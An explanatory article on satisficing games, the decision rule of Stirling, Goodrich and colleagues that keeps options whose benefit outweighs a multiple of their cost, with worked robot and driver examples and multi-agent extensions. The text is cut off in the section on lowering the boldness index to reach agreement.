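# Satisficing games: accepting options whose benefit outweighs a multiple of their cost

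## What is a satisficing game, and what problem was it meant to solve?

A satisficing game is a mathematical model of choice in which an agent or group of agents keeps every option whose benefit is at least a chosen multiple of its cost. Wynn Stirling and Michael Goodrich, an electrical engineer and a computer scientist at Brigham Young University, developed the idea with several colleagues from the 1990s onwards. They wanted a decision rule for individual machines and for groups of machines that have to cooperate. The word "satisficing" comes from the economist Herbert Simon and means settling for an option that is good enough.

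People often judge an option by weighing what they could gain against what they could lose. *Satisficing Revisited* (Goodrich, Stirling and Boer, 1999) gives the example of a driver who has spent a long time behind a slower car on a nearly empty road. Passing would be better, but following still brings the driver closer to the destination, and that benefit outweighs the lost time and the risk. Following is therefore good enough, and passing is optional. If the car ahead slowed to walking pace, the lost time would outweigh the progress and the driver would have to do something else. In the notation Stirling and his colleagues later adopted, an agent keeps option u if pS(u) ≥ b·pR(u). The selectability pS measures how far the option serves the goal, the rejectability pR measures what it uses up or puts at risk, and the boldness index b is the chosen multiple.

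### Expected utility and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Most decision theory starts from a different instruction: choose the option with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. If an option P leads to outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected utility is

V(P) = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ),

the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* illustrates this with two bets. One offers equal chances of losing €10 and winning €20. If utility is simply money, that bet has an expected value of €5. The other bet has the same prizes but a two-thirds chance of losing, which brings the expected value down to zero, so a maximizer prefers the bet with equal chances.

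John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as though maximizing such an average. One condition is that the agent can rank any two gambles, and that the rankings never run in a circle. This condition matters here because an agent can call an option "best" only after comparing it with all the others.

Game theory applies the same idea to several agents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that each player chooses a strategy, the combination of strategies determines the outcome, and a payoff function gives the value of that outcome to each player. A payoff matrix is a table of these values.

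Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002) use the Prisoner's Dilemma as their main example in *Satisficing Equilibria*. The police hold two suspects, X1 and X2, and keep them from communicating. Each can confess and give evidence against the other, or stonewall. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets the maximum sentence. If both stonewall, both get short sentences, and if both confess, both get medium ones. The matrix below ranks the four results for each prisoner from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with X1's rank first.

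| | X2 stonewalls | X2 confesses |
|---|---|---|
| X1 stonewalls | (3, 3) | (1, 4) |
| X1 confesses | (4, 1) | (2, 2) |

A player's best reply is the option with the highest payoff for that player, given what the other player does. If X2 stonewalls, X1 gets 3 by stonewalling and 4 by confessing. If X2 confesses, X1 gets 1 by stonewalling and 2 by confessing. Confessing is therefore X1's best reply in both cases, and by symmetry it is X2's too.

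In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own option. The only Nash equilibrium here is for both prisoners to confess, and each reaches it by reasoning correctly from self-interest. A joint choice is Pareto optimal if no other joint choice makes one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual confession is the only joint choice in the table that is not Pareto optimal, because both prisoners would do better if both stonewalled.

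### Simon's aspiration levels

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that anyone performs such calculations when a choice is at all complex, and he proposed a simpler procedure. The agent sets an aspiration level, the least result that would count as satisfactory, then examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches that level.

Simon's main example is the sale of a house. The seller regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before the next arrives, so there is never a full list from which to pick the highest. Simon also tried the approach on two positions from the middle of a chess game. A sequence of sixteen moves allowed about 10²⁴ variations. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, he cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100.

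Simon suggested that the level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. He also worked out that the ideal acceptance price for the house on any given day is the price the seller can expect to get later if it does not sell that day. But to compute this, the seller needs nearly complete information about the probabilities of future offers. A seller without that information starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as offers come in.

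### Objections to aspiration levels and to standard game theory

Stirling and colleagues object that aspiration levels are arbitrary. An agent needlessly gives up performance if it sets the level too low, and may find that no option qualifies if it sets the level too high. To set it well, the agent has to know roughly what is attainable, and finding that out means searching for the optimum, which satisficing was supposed to avoid.

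Simon's calculation for the house seller partly supports this objection, since the ideal price depends on information that the seller lacks. But Simon's answer was to let the level move with experience, which does not require anyone to find the optimum first. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, surveyed more than sixty years of research and found that Simon's kind of satisficing typically does worse than optimizing when the agent knows the probabilities, but can be highly effective when the agent does not. The objection has more force when several agents decide together, because what is satisfactory for one may depend on what is satisfactory for another. Simon's house seller only has to watch a stream of offers, so the example is little help in working out how two such levels should settle. The benefit-and-cost rule also leaves a free choice, because somebody still has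 to pick the multiple b.

Other researchers had tried to fix Simon's idea by adding the cost of computation to the utility function and maximizing the result. Goodrich and colleagues reply that this is still optimization, with a different criterion, and that its advocates do not explain how an agent would choose that criterion in the middle of a task.

In *A Praxeology for Rational Negotiation* (2001), Stirling and Moon object that agents in standard game theory can condition their preferences on others' choices, but not on others' preferences about those choices. In the matrix above, for example, X1's payoff depends on what X2 does but not on what X2 wants. They think this is a poor basis for designing agents that negotiate, since an agent that considers only its own interest has little reason to lower its demands to reach an agreement.

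A game theorist can answer that payoffs may include anything a player cares about, including the fate of the other prisoner. Suppose we treat the ranks in the matrix as quantities, and each prisoner cares about the sum of both prisoners' payoffs. Mutual stonewalling is then worth 6 to each of them, a split choice 5 and mutual confession 4, so stonewalling is the best reply whatever the other does. The dilemma disappears, but only because the prisoners are now playing a different game. Stirling and Moon concede that one can rewrite utilities this way, but dismiss it as "little more than a device to trick individual rationality".

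This concession means that ordinary game theory can represent unselfish agents, so the remaining complaint is about what a designer can conveniently express. Someone programming two delivery robots might want one to give way at a narrow door if the other strongly prefers to go first, and to keep going otherwise. This is a conditional preference, one that holds on the supposition that another agent favours or rejects a particular option. Stirling and his colleagues wanted designers to be able to write such preferences down directly and build the whole group's preferences from them, without inventing a "superplayer", a fictitious single agent that chooses on the group's behalf.

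Their profession partly explains this. In *Rationality*, the opening chapter of his book on the subject, Stirling (2003) distinguishes scientists, who model things that already exist, from engineers, who create new ones. An economist studying markets assumes self-interest, which observation may support or undermine, while an engineer building a team of robots decides how self-interested they will be.

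### Best, better and good

Stirling and colleagues use the three degrees of comparison from grammar to show where their method fits. "Best," the superlative, stands for optimization, in which an agent ranks every option against the rest. "Good," the positive, stands for rules of thumb, which rest on experience or expert authority and involve no ranking. Their example is tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won a well-known tournament organized by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Stirling and colleagues object that an agent following a rule of thumb cannot check whether its results are good enough.

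The satisficing rule lies between the two, at "better", the comparative degree. "Better" usually compares one option with another, but here the agent compares two features of the same option, asking whether its benefit makes up for its cost. In this scheme, comparisons between options are called extrinsic and comparisons within a single option intrinsic. In 1990 the economist David Kreps had called for a "middle ground" between hyperrational behaviour and ad hoc rules, and intrinsic comparison is meant to provide one.

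Stirling and his colleagues do not claim that comparing benefits with costs is new. Economists had used cost-benefit analysis since the 1930s, at first for flood-control projects, and approved a project if its benefits exceeded its costs in money. The philosopher Isaac Levi had proposed a similar test for beliefs, and Stirling and his colleagues took their mathematics from it.

Simon's place in this scheme is less settled. In 1999 Goodrich and colleagues called his satisficing the best-known example of the comparative approach. They treated an aspiration level as a special case of their own rule, with the same standard for every option. A diner who insists on a meal rated at least seven out of ten applies Simon's test, while one who expects more from a more expensive restaurant applies theirs. By 2002 Stirling and colleagues were instead stressing the contrast, and they classed Simon's method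 as extrinsic because the aspiration level comes from outside the option under review. Both descriptions fit the mathematics. The main practical difference between the two tests is whether the standard rises with the option's cost.

In this middle position, the agent no longer has to find the best option, but it does have to put benefits and costs into comparable units, which a rule of thumb never requires. Several options may pass, so the agent also needs a way to choose among them. Stirling and colleagues leave that choice to the disposition of the decision maker, who may be short of money or may not care about the expense.

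### From the 1990s papers to the 2003 book

The work began in control engineering, which deals with steering machines and processes. Stirling applied Levi's theory to control problems in 1993. In *A Theory of Satisficing Decisions and Control*, submitted in 1995, Goodrich, Stirling and Frost (1998) scored each possible control action for "accuracy", or how well it serves the controller's goal, and for "liability", or what it costs and what it exposes the system to. Economists already used costs and benefits to decide when to stop searching for an optimum, but the three engineers used them to decide which actions are acceptable, without searching for an optimum at all.

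A 1996 conference paper addressed coordination among several agents, and *Satisficing Games* (Stirling and Goodrich, 1999) gave the multi-agent theory its name. It covered the Prisoner's Dilemma and the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Stirling and Moon published work on negotiation in 2001. The 2002 paper with Dennis Packard, a philosopher at Brigham Young, defined a satisficing equilibrium as an option that passes the test of benefit against cost and that no other option beats on one without losing on the other. Pradelski and Tarbush (2024), in *Satisficing Equilibrium*, use almost the same name for a separate concept in the economics of bounded rationality.

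Stirling brought the material together in *Satisficing Games and Decision Making* (Cambridge University Press, 2003). Its chapter "Praxeology" contrasts maximizing expected utility with seeking acceptable tradeoffs. In a review of the book, Andrew (2005) noted that readers usually take satisficing to mean optimization stopped early, and that Stirling was arguing for something more.

Stirling and colleagues meant their method to supplement game theory, describing it as "an additional tool, not as a competitor, and certainly not as a ...". They recommend it where complexity and uncertainty make optimization difficult or inappropriate. In *Equanimity*, another chapter of the book, Stirling (2003) adds that if an optimal option exists, it ought to be among those that pass. The 2002 paper leaves it to psychologists to test whether people actually choose this way.

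## How does the rule decide which options are good enough?

The acceptance rule, pS(u) ≥ b·pR(u), grew out of Isaac Levi's work on when to accept an answer that the evidence does not fully settle. Stirling and his colleagues replaced beliefs with actions and kept most of Levi's mathematics.

### Levi's rule for accepting beliefs

In *Degrees of Belief*, Levi (2005) describes an inquirer who has a list of possible answers to a question, exactly one of which is true. The inquirer decides which answers to reject and suspends judgment among the rest.

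Levi holds that the inquirer should try both to avoid error and to gain valuable information. Someone who cared only about avoiding error would never reject any answer, because one of the answers on the list must be true and it is always safe to believe just that. If they cared only about information, they would reject every answer, which is a contradiction but rules out more than any consistent belief does.

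Each answer x therefore has two numbers. Q(x) is the probability that x is true, given what the inquirer already believes. M(x) is the informational value of rejecting x. M depends on what the inquirer wants from an answer, such as simplicity or explanatory power. An answer that explains a lot has a low M because the inquirer gains little by rejecting it. The values of M sum to 1, as probabilities do, but they do not measure how likely anything is. Stirling and Moon distinguish informational value from the "value of information" in decision theory, which is the expected utility an agent gains when its uncertainty shrinks.

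The inquirer gives some weight w to avoiding error and the remaining weight, 1 − w, to gaining information. Levi shows that the best policy is then to reject x if

Q(x) < q·M(x), where q = (1 − w)/w.

He calls q the index of boldness. An inquirer with a high q puts more weight on information, and so rejects more answers and runs a greater risk of rejecting the true one.

Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, gives the example of someone who wants to predict the colour of a liquid after a chemical reaction because the experiment would be difficult or expensive. The probability is 0.9 for red, 0.09 for white and 0.01 for blue, and M is 1/3 for each colour. If q is 0.3, a colour needs a probability of at least 0.1 to survive, so only red is left. If q is 0.2, a colour needs only about 0.067, so white survives too. This less bold inquirer can conclude only that the liquid will be red or white,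 and may decide to run the experiment.

Olsson reaches the same verdicts by scoring whole conclusions. A conclusion's score is its expected utility, which is its probability minus q times its M. At q = 0.3, "red" scores 0.8 and "red or white" scores 0.79. At q = 0.2, "red" scores about 0.83 and "red or white" about 0.86. The two methods agree because a conclusion's score is the sum of the scores of the colours it allows. Adding white raises the total only if white's probability exceeds q times its M, so the inquirer can test each colour separately.

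Levi also lets the inquirer repeat the test on the surviving answers until no more fail. At q = 0.2, eliminating blue raises white's probability to about 0.091. But M is now 1/2 for each of the two remaining colours, so white needs a probability of 0.1 and fails. The less bold inquirer reaches red after two rounds. Stirling and colleagues' version for actions applies the test only once.

Levi limits q to values from 0 to 1 because he thinks no conclusion that introduces an error should be worth more than one that avoids error. Olsson explains the limit by asking when the inquirer would prefer a contradiction to keeping every answer open. A contradiction has probability 0 and leaves no answers open, so it scores 0. Keeping every answer open scores 1 − q, so the contradiction would score higher if q were greater than 1.

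### From beliefs to actions

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote that scientists look for "interesting truth", not just truth. Stirling and colleagues adapt this idea to action, saying that an agent looks for "efficient success". They replace each part of Levi's theory with a practical counterpart.

| Levi's theory of belief | Stirling and colleagues' theory of action |
|---|---|
| Possible answer | Option u |
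| Probability that the answer is true, Q | Selectability, pS |
| Informational value of rejecting the answer, M | Rejectability, pR |
| Avoiding error | Avoiding failure |
| Gaining information | Conserving resources |

The resources may be money, materials, energy or safety. Selectability and rejectability are both mass functions, meaning that each is a set of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. In effect, the agent divides one unit of benefit and one unit of cost among its options. Stirling and colleagues say this makes the two scores comparable, which is useful when, for example, success and battery charge have no natural common unit. They also usually assume that every option has some cost or risk, so pR is never zero.

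The analogy is inexact because only one of Levi's answers can be true, whereas several actions, or none, might succeed. The cost of leaving options open also differs. An inquirer who suspends judgment between red and white goes without the information that rejecting either would have brought. An agent that keeps three options will carry out only one and incur only its cost, but the mathematics includes the costs of all three.

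We could read this charge as a reserve. Stirling and colleagues say that rejecting an option frees resources for the others, which makes sense if the agent has to keep resources ready for everything it might still do, but less sense if it is about to choose. This difficulty matters less than it might seem, because the final rule compares each option's benefit only with that option's own cost.

### Deriving the rule

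In an invented example, a delivery robot has four possible routes. Selectability measures how well a route serves the goal of on-time delivery, and rejectability measures how much battery charge it uses. Route A serves this goal best but uses by far the most charge.

| Route | Selectability pS | Rejectability pR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 |

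The robot has to decide which set of routes to keep. Call this set K. Stirling and colleagues begin by supposing that a particular option u would succeed, and ask how good it would then be to have kept K. They call the answer praxeic utility, from "praxeology", the study of efficient action:

φ(K, u) = w·1[u ∈ K] + (1 − w)·(1 − Σ_{v∈K} pR(v)).

The term 1[u ∈ K] equals 1 if the set K contains the successful option u, which means the agent has avoided failure, and 0 otherwise. The term in the last pair of brackets is the share of resources the agent saves by rejecting everything outside K. The weight w, between 0 and 1, reflects how much the agent cares about avoiding failure compared with saving resources.

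Stirling and Moon say that rejecting an option saves pR(u). Stirling and colleagues give the saving as 1 − pR(u) at one point in their 2002 paper, but their formula agrees with Stirling and Moon's earlier version.

Suppose the robot gives both aims equal weight, so w = 1/2, and route B would succeed. Keeping only B gives 1/2 + 1/2·(1 − 0.2) = 0.9. Keeping all four routes gives 1/2 + 0 = 0.5, since the robot avoids failure but saves nothing. Keeping only A gives 0 + 1/2·(1 − 0.5) = 0.25. A robot that knew B would succeed would therefore keep B and reject the rest.

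The robot does not know this. Stirling and colleagues therefore take an average of the praxeic utility over all the options, using selectability as the weights:

Σ_{u∈U} pS(u)·φ(K, u) = w·Σ_{u∈K} pS(u) + (1 − w)·(1 − Σ_{v∈K} pR(v)).

This works like an expected utility, with selectability in place of probability. The second term is the same whichever option succeeds, and the selectabilities sum to 1, so averaging leaves it unchanged.

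Now divide everything by w and write b for (1 − w)/w. The result is

Σ_{u∈K} pS(u) + b − b·Σ_{u∈K} pR(u).

The b standing on its own is the same for every set, so it cannot affect which set is best, and we can drop it. That leaves

Σ_{u∈K} [pS(u) − b·pR(u)].

The expression in brackets is the net score J(u). The value of a set is the sum of its members' net scores, so the best set includes every option with a positive net score and none with a negative one. This means the robot only has to check the sign of four numbers, instead of comparing all sixteen possible sets of routes. An option with a net score of zero doesn't change the total, so sets with and without it tie. Stirling and colleagues, like Levi, choose the largest of the best sets. The acceptance rule is therefore to keep every option for which pS(u) − b·pR(u) ≥ 0.

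The derivation still involves maximizing, but it maximizes the value of a set of options to keep rather than the value of an action. In his 2003 book, Stirling says that his approach uses the same branches of mathematics as expected utility maximization, including utility theory and probability theory, but combines them differently.

Stirling and colleagues call the rule the praxeic likelihood ratio test. Statisticians use a likelihood ratio test to decide between two hypotheses. They divide the probability of the data under one hypothesis by its probability under the other and compare the result with a threshold. Similarly, when pR(u) is not zero, the acceptance rule keeps u if pS(u)/pR(u) is at least b.

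### What the boldness index does

The boldness index b depends on the weight w. If w = 1/2, b = 1 and the agent gives equal weight to success and to saving resources. If w = 1/3, b = 2, and if w = 2/3, b = 1/2. The table below gives the net scores of the four routes at three values of b.

| Route | pS/pR | Net score at b = 1 | Net score at b = 1.2 | Net score at b = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
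| B | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| D | 1 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.06 |

At b = 1, routes B, C and D pass. Only B has a positive net score, and C and D pass because the agent keeps ties. At b = 1.2 only B passes, and at b = 1.6 no route does.

Route A fails at b = 1 despite having the highest benefit of the four, because it accounts for two-fifths of the total benefit but half of the total cost. Route D passes with the lowest benefit because its cost is also low. A robot that ranked the routes only by how well they served the delivery would have chosen A. Under this rule, the robot would accept A only if battery use were given less weight, with b at 0.8 or lower.

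The ratio pS/pR is the highest b at which an option survives. Levi uses the same ratio for beliefs, with an upper limit of 1, and calls it an answer's degree of unrejectability.

The name "boldness" can be confusing, since an agent with a high b is strict about costs. In his early work Levi called it the "degree of caution", and he changed the name at the suggestion of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The newer name fits beliefs well, because a bold inquirer rejects more answers and is more likely to reject the true one. For actions, an agent with a high b is bold in that it risks rejecting an option that would have succeeded. But it is also careful with its resources, which may be why Stirling and Moon went back to "index of caution".

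### Why something always passes when b is at most 1

Stirling and colleagues prove that the satisficing set is never empty if b ≤ 1. If every option failed, then pS(u) < b·pR(u) would hold for every u. The selectabilities and the rejectabilities each sum to 1 over the whole option set, so adding up these inequalities would give 1 < b, which contradicts b ≤ 1.

If b is greater than 1, the set of accepted options may be empty, though Route B passes for values up to 1.5. At least one option always passes when b is 1 or less, however poor the options are, because each score is scaled to sum to 1 across the options.

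Stirling and colleagues allow b to exceed 1, although Levi does not allow this for q. The difference is reasonable because an inquirer who rejects every answer contradicts a belief that one of them is true, while an agent that rejects every option has only found that none is worth its cost. But a robot that rejects every option still has to do something, even if that is standing still. A designer who wants waiting to be possible can list it as a fifth option with its own scores. Goodrich and colleagues suggest that the agent could instead lower b or learn a new skill that suits the circumstances.

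Stirling and Moon also prove that if any option passes, the option with the highest net score passes. If one option's net score is zero or more, the highest net score can't be negative. The satisficing set then contains an option that is best as measured by benefit minus b times cost. An option that is best by another standard may fail, as route A does.

### Removing dominated options

The acceptance rule can let through options that waste something. Routes B and C use the same amount of charge, but B serves the delivery better, so there is no reason to take C. Stirling and colleagues remove such options with a second test. One option dominates another if it has

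- lower rejectability and at least as much selectability, or
- higher selectability and no more rejectability.

The equilibrium set consists of the options that no other option dominates. For the robot, these are A, B and D. Route A is in the set because no other route offers as much benefit, and D is in it because no other route has as low a cost. The dominance test doesn't use the boldness index b, so the equilibrium set is the same at every b.

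A satisficing equilibrium has to pass both tests. At b = 1 the robot has two, routes B and D. Route C passes the acceptance rule, but B dominates it. No route dominates A, but its cost is too high to pass the acceptance rule. Unlike a Nash equilibrium, a satisficing equilibrium does not require any other players.

The second test can never remove every option that passed the first. If v dominates u, then v has at least as much benefit as u and no more cost, so v passes the first test whenever u does. Starting from any option in the satisficing set, we can therefore keep moving to an option that dominates the current one without leaving the set. Each move is a real improvement, so we never return to an earlier option. With a finite number of options, we must reach one in the set that nothing dominates.

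Unlike the acceptance rule, the dominance test compares options with one another. In Stirling's terms it is extrinsic, which is in tension with the aim of judging each option by its own benefit and cost. Goodrich and colleagues address this by making the test optional. In their view, an agent must ensure its choice is good enough, and may look for something better if it has the time and memory. They warn against relying on dominance alone, since an option can be better than every other option and still be unacceptable. By 2002, Stirling and colleagues had made the test part of the definition of equilibrium.

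Goodrich and colleagues also state that the undominated options are exactly those that maximize some weighted difference between benefit and cost. This is true of routes A, B and D, each of which has the highest net score at some value of b, but not of every list of options. Suppose three options have selectabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and rejectabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. None dominates another, but the middle option never has the highest net score, because the last option scores higher whenever b is below 3 and the first scores higher whenever b is above 2/3.

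### The unnormalized version

In their 1999 paper, Goodrich and colleagues use a form of the rule in which the scores need not sum to 1. The benefit score is accuracy and the cost score is liability, as in the 1998 paper on control, and an option passes if

accuracy(u) ≥ b·liability(u).

Both scores depend on the state of the world as well as the option, so the same action can be good enough in light traffic but not in heavy traffic.

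Goodrich and colleagues derive this version differently. Accuracy is the agent's payoff for accepting an option, and liability is its payoff for rejecting it. They treat liability as equal to the cost of accepting, since an agent that rejects an option avoids that cost. If the agent gives weight w to the first payoff and 1 − w to the second, it does best to accept whenever w·accuracy(u) is at least (1 − w)·liability(u). Dividing by w gives the rule, with b = (1 − w)/w as before. The derivation never adds up scores across options.

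The proof that at least one option always passes no longer works, because it depended on the sums. If every option has a liability of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.2, they all fail at b = 1. Goodrich and colleagues accept this and note that the best available option is sometimes still unacceptable.

They apply the rule to the driver behind the slower car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that following has an accuracy of 0.6 and a liability of 0.4, while passing has an accuracy of 0.9 and the same liability. At b = 1 both are good enough. Passing dominates following because it brings more benefit at the same cost, but the rule still allows the driver to follow. (Following would fail if we rescaled the two accuracies to sum to 1 and did the same with the two liabilities.) If the car in front slows to walking pace, so that the accuracy of following falls to 0.1 and its liability rises to 0.5, following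 fails the test.

Goodrich and colleagues use this rule to explain how people manage their skills. They describe most of a driver's speed control with three skills: keeping to a chosen speed, following another car, and braking. The driver continues with the current skill as long as it passes the test in the current situation, then switches to any skill that does pass. This saves attention because the driver only needs to notice when the current skill is about to become inadequate, rather than list every acceptable skill at every moment.

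This also explains why the driver may follow for miles and then suddenly overtake. Following is acceptable, so the driver has no need to think about alternatives, but eventually notices that passing would be easy and better. Goodrich and colleagues add that people often do not look for such improvements. They cite research on designers, who tended to stop searching once they had a good enough result.

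### Choosing one of the accepted options

An agent can usually carry out only one action, and several may have passed. Goodrich and colleagues allow three ways of choosing among them.

- The agent can take the accepted option with the highest net score. At b = 1 the robot would take route B. This choice depends on b as well: at b = 0.25 all four routes pass, and A has the highest net score, at 0.275 compared with 0.25 for B.
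- The agent can pick at random from accepted options that it has not tried before. A robot that already knew routes B and C would try D, and would learn whether its estimates for D were right.
- The agent can pick any accepted option by an arbitrary process. The robot could take B, C or D, or only B or D if it had removed dominated routes.

An arbitrary choice is enough if the agent searches as Simon's house seller does. Stirling and Moon point out that the agent can examine options one at a time and stop at the first one that passes, using the comparison of benefit and cost instead of a fixed aspiration level. Whichever method the agent uses, Goodrich and colleagues have it check the outcome afterwards. If the route used more charge than expected, the robot corrects its scores for the next delivery, and if the result was not good enough, it may start a new search.

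Goodrich and colleagues think that choosing the option with the highest net score is reasonable for someone designing a machine, but they doubt that it describes people well. Two drivers in the same traffic may behave differently, and so may one driver on different days. They think some of this variation occurs because several actions are good enough, though psychologists might attribute it to noise or uncertainty.

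## How does the rule work when several agents' preferences depend on one another?

With several agents, the acceptance rule stays the same, but the scores are harder to set because an option's benefit and cost to one agent may depend on what the others do and want. Stirling and his colleagues put all these dependencies into one large table of numbers, then use it to calculate scores for the group and for each member.

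### The interdependence function

*Socially Rational Models for Autonomous Agents* (Archibald, Stirling and Nokleby, 2008) describes each agent as two "selves", a selecting self that scores only benefit and a rejecting self that scores only cost. A group of N agents therefore has 2N selves.

The interdependence function is a mass function over all of these selves at once. Let s be a combination of options, one for each agent, that the selecting selves might favour, and let r be a combination that the rejecting selves might want to rule out. The function gives each pair a number p(s; r), which measures the case for choosing s to achieve success while ruling out r to save resources.

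If each of N agents has m options, there are m^N possible combinations for s and as many for r, so the function has m^(2N) entries. That is 16 entries for two agents with two options each, and 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, for five agents with four options each.

Archibald and colleagues assume that a single agent's benefit scores do not depend on its cost scores, since otherwise one set might restate the other. In a group, however, one agent's success can change another's costs. For example, if one robot takes the last charging point, every long route becomes more costly for the robot behind it. A joint function of benefits and costs can represent this dependence.

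### Building the function from conditional preferences

Nobody could fill in a million entries by hand. But the function has the same mathematical form as a joint probability, so a designer can build it from smaller parts with the chain rule:

p(x, y) = p(x | y)·p(y).

In probability theory, p(x | y) is the probability of x if y is true. Here it is the score one agent gives to x, supposing that another agent favours (or rejects) y.

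The two delivery robots at the narrow door can each go or wait. To make robot 1 give way when robot 2 favours going first, the designer gives robot 1 two sets of selectabilities, one for each option robot 2 might favour (all numbers here are invented). If robot 2 favours going, robot 1 assigns 0.9 to waiting and 0.1 to going. If robot 2 favours waiting, robot 1 assigns 1 to going and 0 to waiting.

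If robot 2 gives going a selectability of 0.8, the joint selectability of robot 1 waiting while robot 2 goes is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The table gives joint selectabilities for three versions of robot 2. It also gives joint rejectabilities, which are highest when both robots go because they might collide.

| Robot 1, robot 2 | pS if robot 2 puts 0.8 on going | pS if 0.5 | pS if 0.3 | pR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
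| go, go | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| go, wait | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| wait, go | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| wait, wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

In this example the costs do not depend on the benefits, so each of the 16 entries in the interdependence function is a joint selectability multiplied by a joint rejectability. With robot 2 at 0.8, the entry for favouring (wait, go) and ruling out (go, go) is 0.72 × 0.55 = 0.396.

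Stirling and colleagues define a conditional score by supposing that the other agent puts its entire unit of selectability or rejectability on a single option. Real preferences are usually more divided, so the chain rule weights each of these extreme cases by the other agent's actual score. Robot 1's selectability for waiting is then 0.72 when robot 2 is keen to go and 0.27 when it is not. Archibald and colleagues call this dependence conditional altruism, and contrast it with categorical altruism, in which an agent gives way whether or not the other wants it to.

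For larger groups, Archibald and colleagues draw the dependencies as a network, with one point for each self and an arrow from each self to those it influences. The arrows may not form a loop. This is how a Bayesian network represents a joint probability, and the interdependence function is likewise the product of one conditional score for each point. In their example with three agents, agent 1's selecting self (S₁) influences S₂, S₃ and R₂, and S₂ influences R₁ and R₃, where R stands for a rejecting self. The function is

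pS₁ · pS₂|S₁ · pS₃|S₁ · pR₂|S₁ · pR₁|S₂ · pR₃|S₂.

If each agent has four options, the full function has 4,096 entries, but the designer has to choose only 63 numbers. The reduction depends on the network having few arrows. Archibald and colleagues note that calculating with a general Bayesian network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but they expect practical networks to have few enough arrows for standard algorithms to handle.

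Stirling and Moon advise designers to define benefit and cost in practical terms, write down the conditional preferences they want, and then remove every dependency that does not matter. They give no general procedure for choosing the numbers. In their view, preferences within small clusters of agents determine both the group's preferences and each member's, so the approach is neither bottom-up nor top-down.

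### Joint and individual satisficing sets

To get the group's selectability for a combination, we add up the interdependence function over everything the rejecting selves might rule out. To get its rejectability, we add up over everything the selecting selves might favour:

pS(s) = Σ_r p(s; r) and pR(r) = Σ_s p(s; r).

Summing again over the other agents' options gives a single agent's scores. For example, Robot 1's rejectability for going is 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.7.

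A combination is jointly satisficing if it passes the acceptance rule on the group's scores. An option is individually satisficing if it passes on one agent's scores. Archibald and colleagues call a combination a compromise if it is jointly satisficing and each agent's part in it is individually satisficing.

At b = 1, the group accepts either robot going while the other waits, in all three versions of the example. The individual scores determine which robot goes first. Each robot has a rejectability of 0.7 for going and 0.3 for waiting. When robot 2 puts 0.8 on going, it accepts only going and robot 1 accepts only waiting, so the only compromise is for robot 2 to go first. When robot 2 puts 0.3 on going, it accepts only waiting and robot 1 accepts only going, so robot 1 goes first.

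When robot 2 puts 0.5 on going, each robot accepts only waiting, because the selectability of going is 0.55 for robot 1 and 0.5 for robot 2, both below 0.7. But the group rejects the combination in which both wait because it has no benefit, so the robots have no compromise at b = 1.

Even when agents don't influence one another, the group can accept a combination that includes an option one agent rejects. Suppose agent 1 has an option with a selectability of 0.6 and a rejectability of 0.3, and agent 2 has one with 0.45 and 0.6. If the agents are independent, their joint scores are the products, 0.27 and 0.18. At b = 1, the group accepts the combination though agent 2 rejects its part, because agent 1's high ratio of selectability to rejectability makes up for agent 2's low one. Stirling and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that if the agents are completely independent, the group accepts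 exactly those combinations whose parts are all individually acceptable.

### The negotiation theorem

Stirling and Moon prove what they call the negotiation theorem: if an agent accepts an option, at least one combination that is jointly satisficing for the group includes that option.

To prove it, suppose that no combination containing agent 1's option u₁ is acceptable to the group. Then for every combination w of the other agents' options,

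pS(u₁, w) < b·pR(u₁, w).

Summing these inequalities over every w gives agent 1's own selectability for u₁ on the left and b times its own rejectability for u₁ on the right, so agent 1 rejects u₁. Therefore, if agent 1 accepts u₁, at least one combination containing u₁ must pass the group's test.

Archibald and colleagues extend the theorem to subgroups, each with its own value of b. The result still holds as long as the larger group's b is no higher than the smaller group's. Both papers describe the theorem as giving every agent a seat at the negotiating table, and call it perhaps the weakest condition under which negotiation makes sense.

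It is weak because the other agents may refuse their parts. In the deadlocked version of the door example, robot 1 accepts waiting, and the group accepts robot 1 waiting while robot 2 goes, but robot 2 does not accept going.

The theorem also assumes that each agent's scores are sums of the group's scores, so an agent cannot favour an option if every combination containing it has a low group score. This assumption is reasonable if one engineer designs the whole team. If two companies send their own robots to the same warehouse and each sets its robot's scores separately, there may be no joint function that yields both sets of scores and also describes what the group should do, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing.

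### Lowering b to reach agreement

Stirling and colleagues use an example with two agents to show how joint and individual acceptance can differ. Agent 1 chooses between u and u′, and agent 2 chooses between v and v′.

| Combination | pS | pR | pS/pR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (u, v) | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| (u, v′) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.33 |
| (u′, v) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| (u′, v′) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

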